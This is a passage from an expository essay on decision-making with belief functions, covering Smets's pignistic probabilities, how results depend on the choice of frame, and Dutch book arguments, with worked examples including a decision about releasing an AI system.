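| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 33.7 | 26.25 |
| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41 | 36.25 |

The investor buys stock 4. Suppose someone splits scenario 1 into two cases, one with life on Mars and one without. Life on Mars doesn't affect any payoff, but scenario 1 now counts twice, and stock 2 has the highest average. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, scenario 1 counts only once and stock 4 is best again. Denœux finds this a convincing reason to reject Laplace's rule, and he notes that the pignistic criterion has the same drawback.

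Evidence limits the effect of relisting outcomes, because equal division applies only to the mass on sets with several members. With the investor's earlier masses (0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on {1, 2}, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on all three), the Mars split lowers stock 2 from 43.8 to 43.75 and stock 4 from 33.4 to 30.2, so stock 2 ranks first on both lists. No refinement would put stock 4 ahead of stock 2. Stock 1 can overtake stock 2, but only on a very uneven list, such as one that divides scenario 1 into 20 parts and scenario 3 into 300 and leaves scenario 2 whole. The release decision is more sensitive to the listing, even though it has much less ignorance mass, because a catastrophe loses a hundred times what a success gains.

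### Using every list at once

An agent who sees no reason to prefer one list could consider them all. In *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, Wilson (1993) observes that the frame is often largely arbitrary, so he considers every refinement of it, with the betting probabilities and decisions that result. His main result is that this is equivalent to the standard approach to decisions with belief functions, which gives each act a lower and an upper expected utility. The lower one uses the worst outcome in each focal set, and the upper one uses the best. As Denœux states the theorem, these are the minimum and maximum of the betting expectations over all refinements.

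Under the investor's masses, Stock 1 has a lower expected utility of 29 and an upper expected utility of 35.6. Dividing each focal set's mass equally among its members in the three-scenario list gives 31.8. No refinement of the list can take this value below 29, because the average utility over a set is never less than the utility of its worst member. To come close to 29, a single list has to give nearly all of every focal set's mass to the worst scenario in that set.

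Stock 1 pays least in scenario 3, then in scenario 2, and most in scenario 1. Leaving scenario 1 whole while splitting scenario 2 into N parts and scenario 3 into N² parts therefore lowers the stock's value. When N is large, scenario 2 receives almost all the mass on {1, 2}, and scenario 3 receives almost all the mass on the whole frame. The stock is worth 29.31 with N = 10 and 29.03 with N = 100. Reversing the order of the splits raises the value towards 35.6.

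On a finite list, every scenario in a focal set gets a positive share of the set's mass. The betting expectation can therefore approach the two ends but not reach them, unless the act pays the same throughout each focal set. In the release example, j/(i + j) can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but cannot equal either, so the betting probability of catastrophe is strictly between 0 and 0.04, and the expected utility of release is strictly between −3.04 and 1. The gap makes no practical difference, since a million harmless kinds would bring the probability down to about 0.00000004.

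Smets accepts Wilson's result that the betting probabilities from all possible frames, taken together, are the candidate probabilities that lie between belief and plausibility. He treats this family as a by-product of the belief function, whereas theorists of lower probability start with the family and derive the belief function from it. His interpretation is a fair account of what the numbers mean in his model, but it doesn't help an assessor who has no way of choosing a frame and is left with the interval from 0 to 0.04. Choosing a frame amounts to picking a point in that interval, which other decision rules do openly with a pessimism index.

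### Fixing the frame by the stakes

Smets requires the betting frame to consist of "atoms", each of which can be given a stake independently of the stakes on the others. If the stakes on two outcomes must always be equal, they belong to the same atom. The agent starts from any convenient frame, merges or splits outcomes until the frame meets this condition, and only then divides the masses.

The rule works well for the visitor and the drinks, where the agent can buy coke, wine or beer and what the shop sells determines the list of outcomes. It also resolves the life on Mars example. No stock pays differently in the two halves of scenario 1, so the investor must merge them and buy stock 4. If release is worth the same in all nine harmless futures, they merge into one atom, and the betting probability of catastrophe returns to 0.02.

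But harmless futures are seldom worth exactly the same. Suppose there are four, worth 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02. Because release has a different payoff in each, they count as four atoms, so catastrophe has a betting probability of 0.008 and release is worth 0.19. If all four were worth exactly 1, they would count as a single atom, the betting probability of catastrophe would be 0.02, and release would be worth −1.02. Differences of at most two per cent in the value of success therefore reverse the decision, even though the possible loss is 100. Rounding the four values to one decimal place would reverse it again.

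The rule also makes the choice between two acts depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a bookmaker offers the totally ignorant investor a ticket that pays 10 if scenario 1 occurs and there is life on Mars. The investor can then place different stakes on the two parts of scenario 1, so they become separate atoms. The ticket has an average value of only 2.5, and the investor doesn't want it. But splitting scenario 1 makes stock 2 beat stock 4, so the offer of the ticket changes which stock the investor buys.

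The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for choice in total ignorance, which Denœux sets out. First, if the best act on a long menu also appears on a shorter one drawn from it, it must be best there too. The ticket example violates this axiom. Second, removing a duplicate state, one in which every act has the same consequence as in some other state, must not change which acts are best. The Mars split violates this axiom when the investor does not merge the halves. The other two axioms require that relabelling acts and states make no difference and that the choice respect dominance. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity assumptions, anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses by considering only the worst and best consequences of each act.

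Averaging takes account of the consequences between the best and the worst, so no method of choosing the betting frame can make it satisfy all four conditions. A defender of equal division might accept this, since the alternative is to ignore whether the middle consequences are good or bad. That is reasonable, but it leaves the betting probability somewhat dependent on how the outcomes are listed.

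### Where nobody places stakes

A court that must convict or acquit has no stakes to distribute over the ways a crime might have happened, and neither does a company deciding whether to release an AI system have stakes to distribute over the possible outcomes. The company can work out what each choice would lead to under each outcome, but someone has to list the outcomes first. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice* (2023), which combines Shafer's theory with the transferable belief model, describes this list, called the frame, as the set of possibilities that a decision-maker envisages at a certain time.

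In practice, the list of outcomes can depend on who writes it, and the betting probability changes with the list. A safety engineer might list thirty ways for the system to cause a catastrophe and one way for it to go well, which gives a betting probability of catastrophe of 0.039. A sales manager with the same evidence from the same evaluation might list thirty markets and one catastrophe, which gives 0.0013. The engineer's list is long because she has studied how things go wrong, but the number of failures she can name doesn't measure how likely failure is. Anyone who wants a particular answer can also get it by editing the list, which matters most when the probability must meet a fixed limit.

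The company could prevent such editing by agreeing on a frame before it sees the evaluation, but that would not show that the chosen frame was right. The list of two outcomes is simple, but it amounts to a convention that half of all ignorance counts as catastrophe. A company might adopt that convention out of caution, in which case caution is the reason for the number.

Counting consequences instead of states removes only some of the dependence on how outcomes are listed. Denœux writes the pignistic formula this way, with the masses on the possible consequences of an act. The Mars split then changes nothing, because stock 4 can still pay only 22, 76 or 25. Similarly, release has two consequences, 1 and −100, however many kinds of catastrophe there are, and the betting probability of the bad one is 0.02. But small differences in value can still change the betting probability, because 0.99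 and 1.01 count as separate consequences.

Counting consequences can also favour a worse act over a better one, as it did with acts X and Y earlier. If stock 1's payoff in scenario 2 falls from 25 to 23, the same as in scenario 3, the stock has only two distinct consequences, and its value in total ignorance rises from 28.3 to 30. The investor has also, in effect, given scenario 1 a probability of one half when valuing this stock and one third when valuing the others, so the same betting probability no longer applies to all acts.

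### Other grounds for choosing a frame

Smets himself did not always go by stakes. Smets (1994), in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, considers an agent who bets on the outcome of a chance process and knows only that its probabilities lie in a certain set. For example, an urn might hold balls of which exactly half are black, while the rest are white and red in unknown proportions. Smets derives a belief function for the colour of the next ball, which has these masses:

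| Set of colours | Mass |
|---|---|
| {black} | 1/3 |
| {black, white} | 1/6 |
| {black, red} | 1/6 |
| {white, red} | 1/4 |
| {black, white, red} | 1/12 |

Equal division over the three colours gives black 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/36, or about 0.528, but the agent knows that the chance of black is 0.5. Smets calls betting on this frame "an erroneous strategy". He argues that the right frame pairs each possible composition of the urn with each colour. The betting probability of a colour is then its average chance over all the compositions that the agent considers possible, so black gets 0.5.

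The larger frame gives the sensible answer here because it agrees with a chance the agent already knows, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule about stakes. Someone who bets only on the colour of the next ball must put the same stake on black whatever the composition of the urn. By that rule, all the pairs that contain black belong to one atom, as do those that contain white and those that contain red, which gives the three colours and 0.528 again. An assessor can test a frame against known chances in cases like urns, but nobody knows the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe if its evaluation was worthless.

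Later work has changed the counting but has not offered a rule for choosing the frame. *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* (2008) gives a generalised pignistic formula for outcomes that may overlap. It divides each mass equally among the set's parts in a Venn diagram. Suppose an engineer knows only that component 1 or component 2 has failed. If exactly one can have failed, each has a 1/2 probability of failure. If both may have failed, the diagram has three parts, "only 1", "only 2" and "both". Component 1 has failed in two of them, so its probability of failure is 2/3. The engineer must therefore decide whether the outcomes can overlap, as well as how finely to divide them.

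In his 2019 review, Denœux still called the choice of a betting frame a "critical design issue". He grants that the choice may be natural in some applications, but says that the basis for it is not always clear and that users of the pignistic criterion often overlook the issue.

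## Does acting on betting probabilities protect against sure loss?

Smets bases his case for using probabilities at the pignistic level on the threat of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose whatever happens. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", though Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

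A ticket pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, and an agent's price for it is the amount at which they are equally willing to buy or sell it. If the assessor in the release example uses beliefs as prices, 0.96 for "no catastrophe" and 0 for "catastrophe", an opponent can buy both tickets for 0.96. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the assessor pays 1 and loses 0.04. If the assessor uses plausibilities instead, the opponent can sell them both tickets for 1.04, and the assessor again loses 0.04 because the tickets pay only 1. The betting probabilities, 0.98 and 0.02, add up to 1, so the opponent cannot guarantee a profit by buying or selling both tickets.

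The same is true of any collection of bets made at one time on one list of outcomes. At the betting probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of zero, so the whole collection does too and cannot lose on every outcome. This proof works for any probability distribution, so avoiding sure loss gives no reason to prefer equal division over any other. Smets therefore also needed his axioms when he wrote in 1994 that betting on any probability function other than BetP would be irrational.

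The argument also assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price. An agent who pays at most the belief for a ticket and sells one for at least the plausibility also avoids sure loss. BetP lies between the two, so each of these trades has an expected gain of at least zero under BetP. For a ticket on catastrophe, this agent pays nothing, asks at least 0.04, and refuses to trade at prices in between.

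Smets is concerned with cases where the agent cannot refuse to choose. Suppose an agent who knows nothing about an event A values every act at its worst outcome. The agent must choose once between 0.01 in cash and a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, and once between 0.01 in cash and a ticket that pays 1 if A does not occur. Each ticket might pay nothing, so the agent takes the cash both times and ends up with 0.02, when the two tickets together would have paid 1 for certain. The agent could avoid this by considering the two choices together. With a probability distribution, the agent can value each bet separately, because the values of separate bets add up to the value of the collection. This is the best argument for using a probability at the pignistic level.

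### One event at two prices

The power-plant guard priced circuit state C1 at 1/2 and the equivalent state D1 at 1/3. If he buys a ticket on C1 and sells one on D1, he loses 1/6 per unit staked.

A defender of Smets can answer that bets placed together need a common betting frame, which gives the event a single price. If the only bets on offer are on C1 and D1, then D2 and D3 merge, and the guard prices both tickets at 1/2. If he can also bet on D2 alone, there are three outcomes and both tickets cost 1/3.

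This answer works only if the guard knows about all the bets when he chooses the frame. Suppose that on Monday a bookmaker offers only the ticket on C1, and the guard buys it for 1/2. On Tuesday the bookmaker also offers separate tickets on D1, D2 and D3. The guard now has three outcomes to consider and sells a ticket on D1 for 1/3. He has learned nothing about the circuits between the two trades, and he has lost 1/6. He could protect himself by keeping Monday's frame, but that would break Smets's rule that the frame should depend on the stakes.

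### The murder of Mr Jones

New evidence can also expose the agent to a sure loss, even when the frame stays the same. In an example from Smets and Kennes, a crime boss has Mr Jones murdered by Peter, Paul or Mary. The boss decides between the woman and the men by an even chance, such as a coin toss. An investigator knows this but doesn't know how the boss would choose between Peter and Paul, so puts mass 1/2 on {Mary} and 1/2 on {Peter, Paul}. The betting probabilities are then 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man.

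The police then clear Peter. Under Dempster's conditioning, the mass on {Peter, Paul} moves to {Paul}, so Mary's betting probability stays at 1/2. Someone who had kept only the first betting probabilities and applied Bayes' rule would instead give Mary a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

A bookmaker who knows that the police are about to settle whether Peter did it can profit from this difference. Before the police report, the bookmaker sells the investigator two tickets at the investigator's own prices:

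1. A ticket that pays 1 if Mary is the killer, for 1/2.
2. A ticket that pays 1/2 if Peter is the killer, for 1/8.

If the police clear Peter, the bookmaker offers to buy back the ticket on Mary for 1/2. This is still the investigator's price, so the investigator accepts.

| | Peter is the killer | Police clear Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the two tickets | −5/8 | −5/8 |
| Received for the ticket on Mary | 0 | 1/2 |
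| Received for the ticket on Peter | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 |

The investigator loses 1/8 whether the killer is Peter, Paul or Mary, even though each trade was fair by the betting probabilities when it was made. A Bayesian would have asked 2/3 for the ticket on Mary, and would have gained 1/24 if the police cleared Peter and lost 1/8 if they did not. The probability that the police clear him is 3/4, so the Bayesian's expected gain is zero.

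If the investigator prices a full ticket on Mary at 1/2 both before and after the police clear Peter, the same bets produce a sure loss of half the price of a full ticket on Peter. The investigator avoids this loss only if the ticket on Peter is priced at 0.

### Was Peter ever a candidate?

Let r be the chance that the boss would have sent Paul if the coin had picked a man. Assuming the police were certain to clear Peter if he was innocent, the probability that the boss sent Mary is 1/(1 + r) after the police report. This is 2/3 if r is 1/2, and it is 1/2 only if r is 1, meaning the boss would never have sent Peter. The investigator therefore bets as if r were 1/2 before the report and 1 afterwards.

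Smets argues for keeping 1/2 with his example of the broken circuit from factory A or B. If you learn that factory B put no pink circuits into the machine, your earlier probabilities for three colours rested on a mistake, and everyone agrees that you should start again from your original beliefs. Smets calls this a generic revision. The sensor's report that the one broken circuit is not pink calls for a factual revision, and a Bayesian who had given each colour a probability would apply Bayes' rule. Smets gives the same answer as for the generic revision, because nobody drew the broken circuit at random from a stock of colours. He adds that his model also gives the Bayesian answer once the agent accounts for any random element that is present.

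Voorbraak's *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) draws a related distinction between two ways of updating a set of candidate probabilities. Conditioning applies Bayes' rule to each candidate, while constraining keeps only the candidates that already gave the new information probability 1. In the Jones case, conditioning gives Mary a probability anywhere between 1/2 and 1, depending on r. Constraining leaves only the candidate that gave Peter probability 0, so Mary's probability stays at 1/2, as in the transferable belief model. Constraining would be right if the investigator learned that the boss had never considered Peter, but learning only that Peter did not commit this murder is weaker information.

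Smets can fairly say that the Bayesian's 2/3 depends on guessing r, about which the investigator has no evidence. This is a reason not to believe 2/3, but the investigator made the same guess when pricing the ticket on Peter at 1/4.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

The three prisoners puzzle produces a sure loss without any side bet. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, is chosen at random to be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer truthfully names b. In *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, Zhou and Feng consider an agent who knows nothing about how the jailer chooses when both b and c will go free. Before the jailer speaks, the betting probability that a will be executed is 1/3. Dempster's conditioning on his answer raises it to 1/2.

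The same thing happens if the jailer names c. An observer who reasons this way will sell a ticket on a's execution for 1/3 before the jailer speaks and buy it back for 1/2 afterwards. The observer loses 1/6 for certain, and could have known in advance that the price would rise.

Let s be the chance that the jailer names b when a is the one to be executed. After he names b, a's probability of execution is s/(1 + s), which is 1/2 only if s is 1. After he names c, it is (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is 1/2 only if s is 0. In each case, the observer responds as if the jailer had to give that answer when a was the one to be executed. If the observer knows that the jailer chooses by tossing a coin, the belief function becomes an ordinary probability and a's chance of execution stays at 1/3, in keeping with Smets's remark about random elements.

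### Can the agent avoid the loss?

Smets (1993), in *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*, argued that his transferable belief model (TBM) is safe from sure loss even though its users don't update by Bayes' rule. In his annotated list of publications, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, he described the paper as solving the problem of decisions made over time. Paul Snow argued the opposite in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (1998). Zhou and Feng cite Snow's paper and attribute the vulnerability to the separation of betting from believing.

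The investigator loses 1/8 by buying at the current betting probabilities, updating by Dempster's conditioning and selling at the new ones. Anyone defending the model must therefore change at least one of these three steps.

One possible defence is to hide the updating rule. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with pointing out, in 1967, that departing from Bayes' rule does not by itself expose anyone to a Dutch book. As long as the new prices are probabilities, bets made at those prices alone cannot guarantee a loss. The Dutch book argument for updating by Bayes' rule applies to an agent who has fixed in advance how their probabilities will change after each possible piece of news, because the opponent must know this to choose the right stakes. Dempster's conditioning is such a rule, and Smets published it, so his followers cannot use this defence.

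The investigator could also set today's prices by looking ahead. Mary's ticket will be worth 1/2 if the police clear Peter, which has a betting probability of 3/4, and nothing otherwise, so the investigator can value it today at 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Paul's ticket is also worth 3/8 and Peter's 1/4, and no bookmaker can make a sure profit from these prices. But the investigator knows that Mary had an even chance of being the killer, so anyone who buys her ticket for 3/8 gains 1/8 on average at the investigator's expense. The price is also below the belief of 1/2 in Mary, so it is outside the range of probabilities consistent with the evidence.

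The agent's remaining option is to refuse the bookmaker's first two tickets because of the trades that would follow. This is sensible, but then BetP no longer determines which bets the agent accepts. The agent has to choose among whole plans, and today's betting probabilities are not enough to value a plan that includes later trades at different prices.

### Adding a prior probability

Zhou and Feng remove the conflict by adding a prior probability, pr, over the outcomes. They keep two mass functions. The first, m_D, represents the evidence alone and follows Dempster's rule. The second, m_M, is for making decisions, and it gives more weight to focal sets that the prior makes more probable:

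m_M(A) = m_D(A) × pr(A) / Σ m_D(B) × pr(B), summing over all sets B

Zhou and Feng obtain betting probabilities by dividing the mass m_M of each set among its members in proportion to the prior pr instead of equally. They also change how the masses are updated. When the agent learns that the truth lies in C, only the fraction pr(A ∩ C)/pr(A) of a set A's mass moves to A ∩ C, whereas Dempster's conditioning moves all of it. The masses are then rescaled to sum to 1. Zhou and Feng prove that updating the masses and then converting them gives the same probabilities as converting first and then applying Bayes' rule.

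Suppose that m_M is the investigator's original mass function in the Jones case and that the prior is uniform. The betting probabilities are the same as before, 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man. When the police clear Peter, {Peter, Paul} loses half its members, so only half of its mass, or 1/4, moves to {Paul}. Mary's 1/2 is then two thirds of the remaining 3/4, which is also the Bayesian's probability for Mary.

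If the original masses are taken as m_D, the uniform prior changes them before any news arrives. The set {Peter, Paul} gets twice the weight of {Mary}, and Mary's betting probability falls to 1/3.

| Method | Mary before the police report | Mary after the police clear Peter | Sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable belief model | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Bayes' rule on the first BetP | 1/2 | 2/3 | No |
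| Looking ahead | 3/8 | 1/2 | No |
| Zhou and Feng, masses as m_M | 1/2 | 2/3 | No |
| Zhou and Feng, masses as m_D | 1/3 | 1/2 | No |

Only the two methods that give 2/3 avoid the sure loss and still keep the coin's probabilities. The last method has the same problem in the three prisoners example. Zhou and Feng apply a uniform prior to the four possible combinations of execution and answer, which makes prisoner a's chance of execution 1/2 before the jailer has spoken, though the random choice gave him 1/3.

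Zhou and Feng's model also gives the guard's two tickets the same price. When the agent merges outcomes, Zhou and Feng adjust the prior so that the betting probabilities stay the same. If the guard starts with a uniform prior over D1, D2 and D3, the prior on circuit C becomes 1/3 for C1 and 2/3 for C2, and both tickets cost 1/3. If he had started from circuit C, both could have cost 1/2. The guard now has to choose a prior instead of a frame, and he has no evidence for that choice. Zhou and Feng note that their transformation satisfies all of Smets's requirements except anonymity. The model is consistent, but it depends on the kind of prior that belief functions were meant to make unnecessary.

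### One large decision

The sure-loss argument gives the company in the release example no reason to calculate a betting probability of 0.02. The company decides only once whether to release the AI system, it faces no bookmaker, and neither act is worse than the other in every outcome. A cautious assessor who values each focal set at its worst outcome would hold the system back, and an optimistic one who uses the best outcomes would release it. One of them may be unwise, but neither accepts a sure loss.

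Defenders of the sure-loss argument usually reply that valuing the same thing at two prices is a fault even if nobody profits from it, and that the bookmaker only serves to expose the fault. This reply has some practical force in an organisation, where several departments may make decisions that depend on the same event. Suppose that the insurance department lists two outcomes and pays 2 for every 100 of cover against a catastrophe. The sales department lists nine kinds of success and one catastrophe, and sells customers the same cover for 0.4. If a catastrophe happens, the insurer's payment to the company covers what it owes its customers, so the company loses 1.6 whether it happens or not. The departments could prevent this by agreeing on a frame, although the argument doesn't determine which frame they should use.

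The problem over time arises if the company will reconsider its decision after a test whose possible results it already knows. An opponent can exploit this only if the company follows a known updating rule and acts at each stage on its current betting probabilities. Smets's own argument requires an agent who values choices one at a time and a common frame for all of them. The company can avoid the sure loss by deciding before the test what it will do after each result, using a single probability distribution to compare the plans. It will then act as if it were updating by Bayes' rule, so keeping the belief function affects its choices only when it receives evidence it did not plan for.

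## What is lost in the reduction, and what survives it?

Two different belief functions can produce the same betting probability, and an assessor who acts on that probability will treat them alike. In the release example, catastrophe has a betting probability of 0.02. A second AI system might be of a type with such a long record that the assessor knows 2 per cent of these systems cause a catastrophe (this figure is also invented). The assessor would then put mass 0.02 on "catastrophe", 0.98 on "no catastrophe" and none on the whole frame, so the betting probability of catastrophe would again be 0.02.

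| | Release example | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on "no catastrophe" | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Mass on "catastrophe" | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mass on the whole frame | 0.04 | 0 |
| Belief and plausibility of catastrophe | 0 and 0.04 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
| BetP(catastrophe) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected utility of release | −1.02 | −1.02 |

These are the two ends of a range. Any mass c between 0 and 0.02 on "catastrophe", with 0.96 + c on "no catastrophe" and 0.04 − 2c on the whole frame, also gives "catastrophe" a probability of 0.02. The loss grows quickly with the size of the frame. With ten outcomes, an assessor can set 1,022 masses freely, and equal division reduces them to nine free probabilities.

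*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) describes BetP as the centre of mass of the set of probability distributions that lie between belief and plausibility. More exactly, BetP is an average of the set's corners, counting one corner for each order of arrival in the Shapley calculation. The conversion keeps the set's centre and discards its size.

### Working back from a bet

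An outsider who sees only the assessor's bets can still infer something about the beliefs behind them. The usual subjectivist method takes an agent's prices for lottery tickets as degrees of belief. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New semantics for quantitative possibility theory*, proposed a "less drastic" interpretation, in which the prices come from a belief function by equal division. Many belief functions can produce the same prices, so they looked for the least informative one. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2008) proved that it is unique and that its focal sets are nested.

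Once the sets are nested, the betting probabilities fix the masses. List the outcomes from most to least probable, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, and let Aᵢ be the set of the first i outcomes. Outcome i belongs to every set that contains outcome i + 1, and also to Aᵢ. The difference between their probabilities is therefore the share that each member gets from Aᵢ, so

m(Aᵢ) = i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁), with pₙ₊₁ = 0

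No other belief function with the same betting probabilities gives any outcome a higher plausibility than the nested one does. Any set that contains two outcomes gives them equal shares of its mass, so the shares that outcome k receives from sets that also contain outcome j cannot total more than the betting probability of either. The plausibility of j is the sum of the shares that sets containing j give to all their outcomes, so it is at most Σ min(pⱼ, pₖ), summing over all outcomes k. The nested masses reach this limit for every outcome.

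For a betting probability of 0.02 on catastrophe, the formula gives 0.96 on "no catastrophe" and 0.04 on the whole frame, the same masses as in the release example. It also recovers the original masses from the juror's betting probabilities in the murder case (0.45, 0.45 and 0.1). But it does not recover the masses for the visitor's drinks, which were 0.3 on {wine}, 0.5 on {coke, beer} and 0.2 on all three. It returns 0.05 on {wine} and 0.95 on all three. The formula could not recover the original masses because their focal sets were not nested.

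Dubois and colleagues claim that their solution is the least biased representation of the agent's knowledge that fits the observed bets. That is a reasonable rule for an outsider who does not want to credit the agent with evidence the agent may lack. But it can be badly wrong about a particular agent. For example, it represents someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and bets on heads at one half as totally ignorant. Bets set only an upper limit on an agent's ignorance. A board that hears "2 per cent" from its assessor can infer that the ignorance mass is at most 0.04, but it might be 0.

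### Ellsberg's urn

Treating known and unknown odds alike conflicts with how most people choose. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather hold a ticket that pays 100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than one that pays 100 if it is black. Most also prefer a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

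The evidence about the urn puts mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}.

| Ticket pays 100 if the ball is | Belief | Plausibility | BetP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

An agent who uses BetP is indifferent between the red and black tickets, and between the two double-colour tickets. If the black ticket paid 101, this agent would choose it over the red one. Smets's other method for urns, which averages the chance of each colour over all possible compositions, also gives black 1/3. The common preferences match the belief column instead. A buyer who values every focal set at its worst outcome would pay 33 for the red ticket and nothing for the black one.

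There is a good argument that the common preferences are a mistake. If you can choose between betting on black and betting on yellow, you can toss a coin to decide, and your chance of winning is then one third whatever the mixture in the urn, the same as for red. So the unknown proportion gives you no reason to avoid the bet. The coin creates the even split that equal division merely assumes. A company deciding on a release cannot create such a split, because nothing it does can make half of all worthless evaluations belong to safe systems. The urn example therefore supports equal division only where the agent can randomise in this way.

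### What new evidence reveals

An assessor who has kept the masses can still distinguish the measured risk from the release example, and the difference affects later choices. The outside tester's warning put 0.5 on "catastrophe" and 0.5 on the whole frame. Combining it with the measured risk gives 0.02 on "catastrophe", 0.49 on "no catastrophe" and 0.49 on the empty set, so the betting probability of catastrophe is 0.02/0.51, or 0.039. Combining the same warning with the release example gives a betting probability of 0.03/0.52, or 0.058.

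The warning halves the weight on "no catastrophe" in both cases. In the release example, it also moves half of the ignorance mass from the whole frame to "catastrophe". All of that moved mass then counts toward the probability of catastrophe, whereas equal division had counted only half of it.

If a catastrophe has a utility of −100, the assessor would hold back both systems before and after the warning. If it had a utility of −20, release would have an expected utility of 1 − 21p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. Before the warning, this would be 0.58 for both systems. After it, it would be 0.18 for the system with the measured risk and −0.21 for the other. The assessor would then release the first and hold back the second, although both started with the same betting probability.

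A Bayesian would give both systems the same final probability if both start at 0.02 and the warning is equally strong evidence of catastrophe in each, because Bayes' rule needs only the starting probability and the strength of the evidence. The gap between 0.039 and 0.058 comes from Dempster's rule, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that rule.

Evidence about the evaluation gives a less controversial case. Suppose an auditor finds that the team's tests were worthless. The assessor then withdraws the finding, which leaves total ignorance and a betting probability of one half. An audit that confirms the other system's long record leaves its risk at 0.02. A Bayesian who had recorded how each 0.02 arose would agree with both results, but someone who had kept only the number could not work out either.

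### Reducing too early

The result also depends on whether the assessor combines the evidence before or after reducing it. Suppose a second, independent evaluation also finds "no catastrophe" with a reliability of 0.9, so that a mass of 0.9 goes to "no catastrophe" and 0.1 to the whole frame.

Combining the belief functions first gives a mass of 0.996 on "no catastrophe" and 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 on the whole frame, so the betting probability of catastrophe is 0.0020.

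Reducing first gives catastrophe a betting probability of 0.02 from one evaluation and 0.05 from the other. Dempster's rule then multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and rescales them:

(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.001/0.932 = 0.0011

If the assessor reduces only the earlier evaluation, the answer is 0.00204, so nearly all the difference comes from reducing the new one. Before reduction, the new evaluation makes "no catastrophe" ten times as plausible as "catastrophe" (1 against 0.1). After equal division the ratio is 19 to 1 (0.95 against 0.05). Equal division adds half of the evaluation's ignorance to the support for "no catastrophe", which the evaluation already favoured.

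The relative error grows with each report. With three evaluations, each of reliability 0.9, combining first gives a risk of 0.0005 and reducing first gives 0.00015. With five, the risks are 0.000005 and 0.0000004, a twelvefold difference. An organisation that multiplies together its teams' betting probabilities will understate the risk when all the teams report safety. Some rival conversions give the same answer in both orders.

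The figure 0.0011 can be justified under one assumption. A Bayesian who starts from even odds gets exactly this figure by assuming that a worthless evaluation is as likely to report a catastrophe as not, which makes agreement between two evaluations evidence that both are sound. If a worthless evaluation always reports "no catastrophe", agreement is not evidence of soundness, and the Bayesian gets 0.0040. The transferable belief model gives a figure between the two. A bad safety test probably misses real dangers more often than it reports false ones, so early reduction is likely to underestimate the risk.

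### When another test is worth paying for

The width of the interval between belief and plausibility also helps the assessor decide whether to look for more evidence. If a catastrophe is again valued at −100, the company would hold the system back in both cases. Suppose the company can buy an audit that establishes for certain whether its evidence is sound.

In the release example, the audit has a 0.96 chance of confirming the evaluation. If it does, the assessor is sure of "no catastrophe" and release is worth 1. Otherwise the company holds the system back and gets 0. The audit is therefore worth up to 0.96. In the measured case, the audit only confirms that the risk is 2 per cent, so the company holds the system back as before and the audit is worth nothing. The betting probability is the same in both cases, so the company cannot decide from it whether to pay for the audit.

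But the interval's width does not measure the value of testing in general. Knowing the outcome in advance would be worth 0.98 in both cases. The second evaluation above, with a reliability of 0.9, also lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 0.0020 in both, which makes release worth about 0.8. A wide interval is a reason to examine the existing evidence if someone can, but an assessor may have no test that would narrow the interval.

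### The charge against the model, and Smets's reply

The loss of information leads to a simple charge against the transferable belief model:

1. Evidence theory exists to separate ignorance from measured risk.
2. This separation matters when someone has to choose.
3. The pignistic transformation removes the separation when someone has to choose.

If all three statements are true, the model discards what the theory was built to provide at the moment when the agent needs it.

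The claim about the purpose of evidence theory is too narrow. Denœux attributes much of the theory's appeal to its generality, since it can represent logical information, probabilities and any mixture of the two. Smets also values it because it lets an agent reason without a prior probability. His generalised Bayesian theorem turns the probability of an observation under each hypothesis into a belief function over the hypotheses. Suppose a symptom has probability 0.8 under one disease and 0.2 under another, and the doctor knows nothing about how common either is. The theorem gives 0.64 to the first disease, 0.04 to the second, 0.16 to the pair and 0.16 to the empty set. The betting probability of the first disease is then 0.72/0.84, or 0.857. A Bayesian who treated the diseases as equally common would get 0.8. So using belief functions to process the evidence before the reduction can affect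 even a single choice.

Smets holds that beliefs show only in decisions, so he can hardly deny that the separation must matter for choice. But an agent makes many choices, including whether to run another test and what to do after the result, and the separation could matter for those without affecting the choice at hand.

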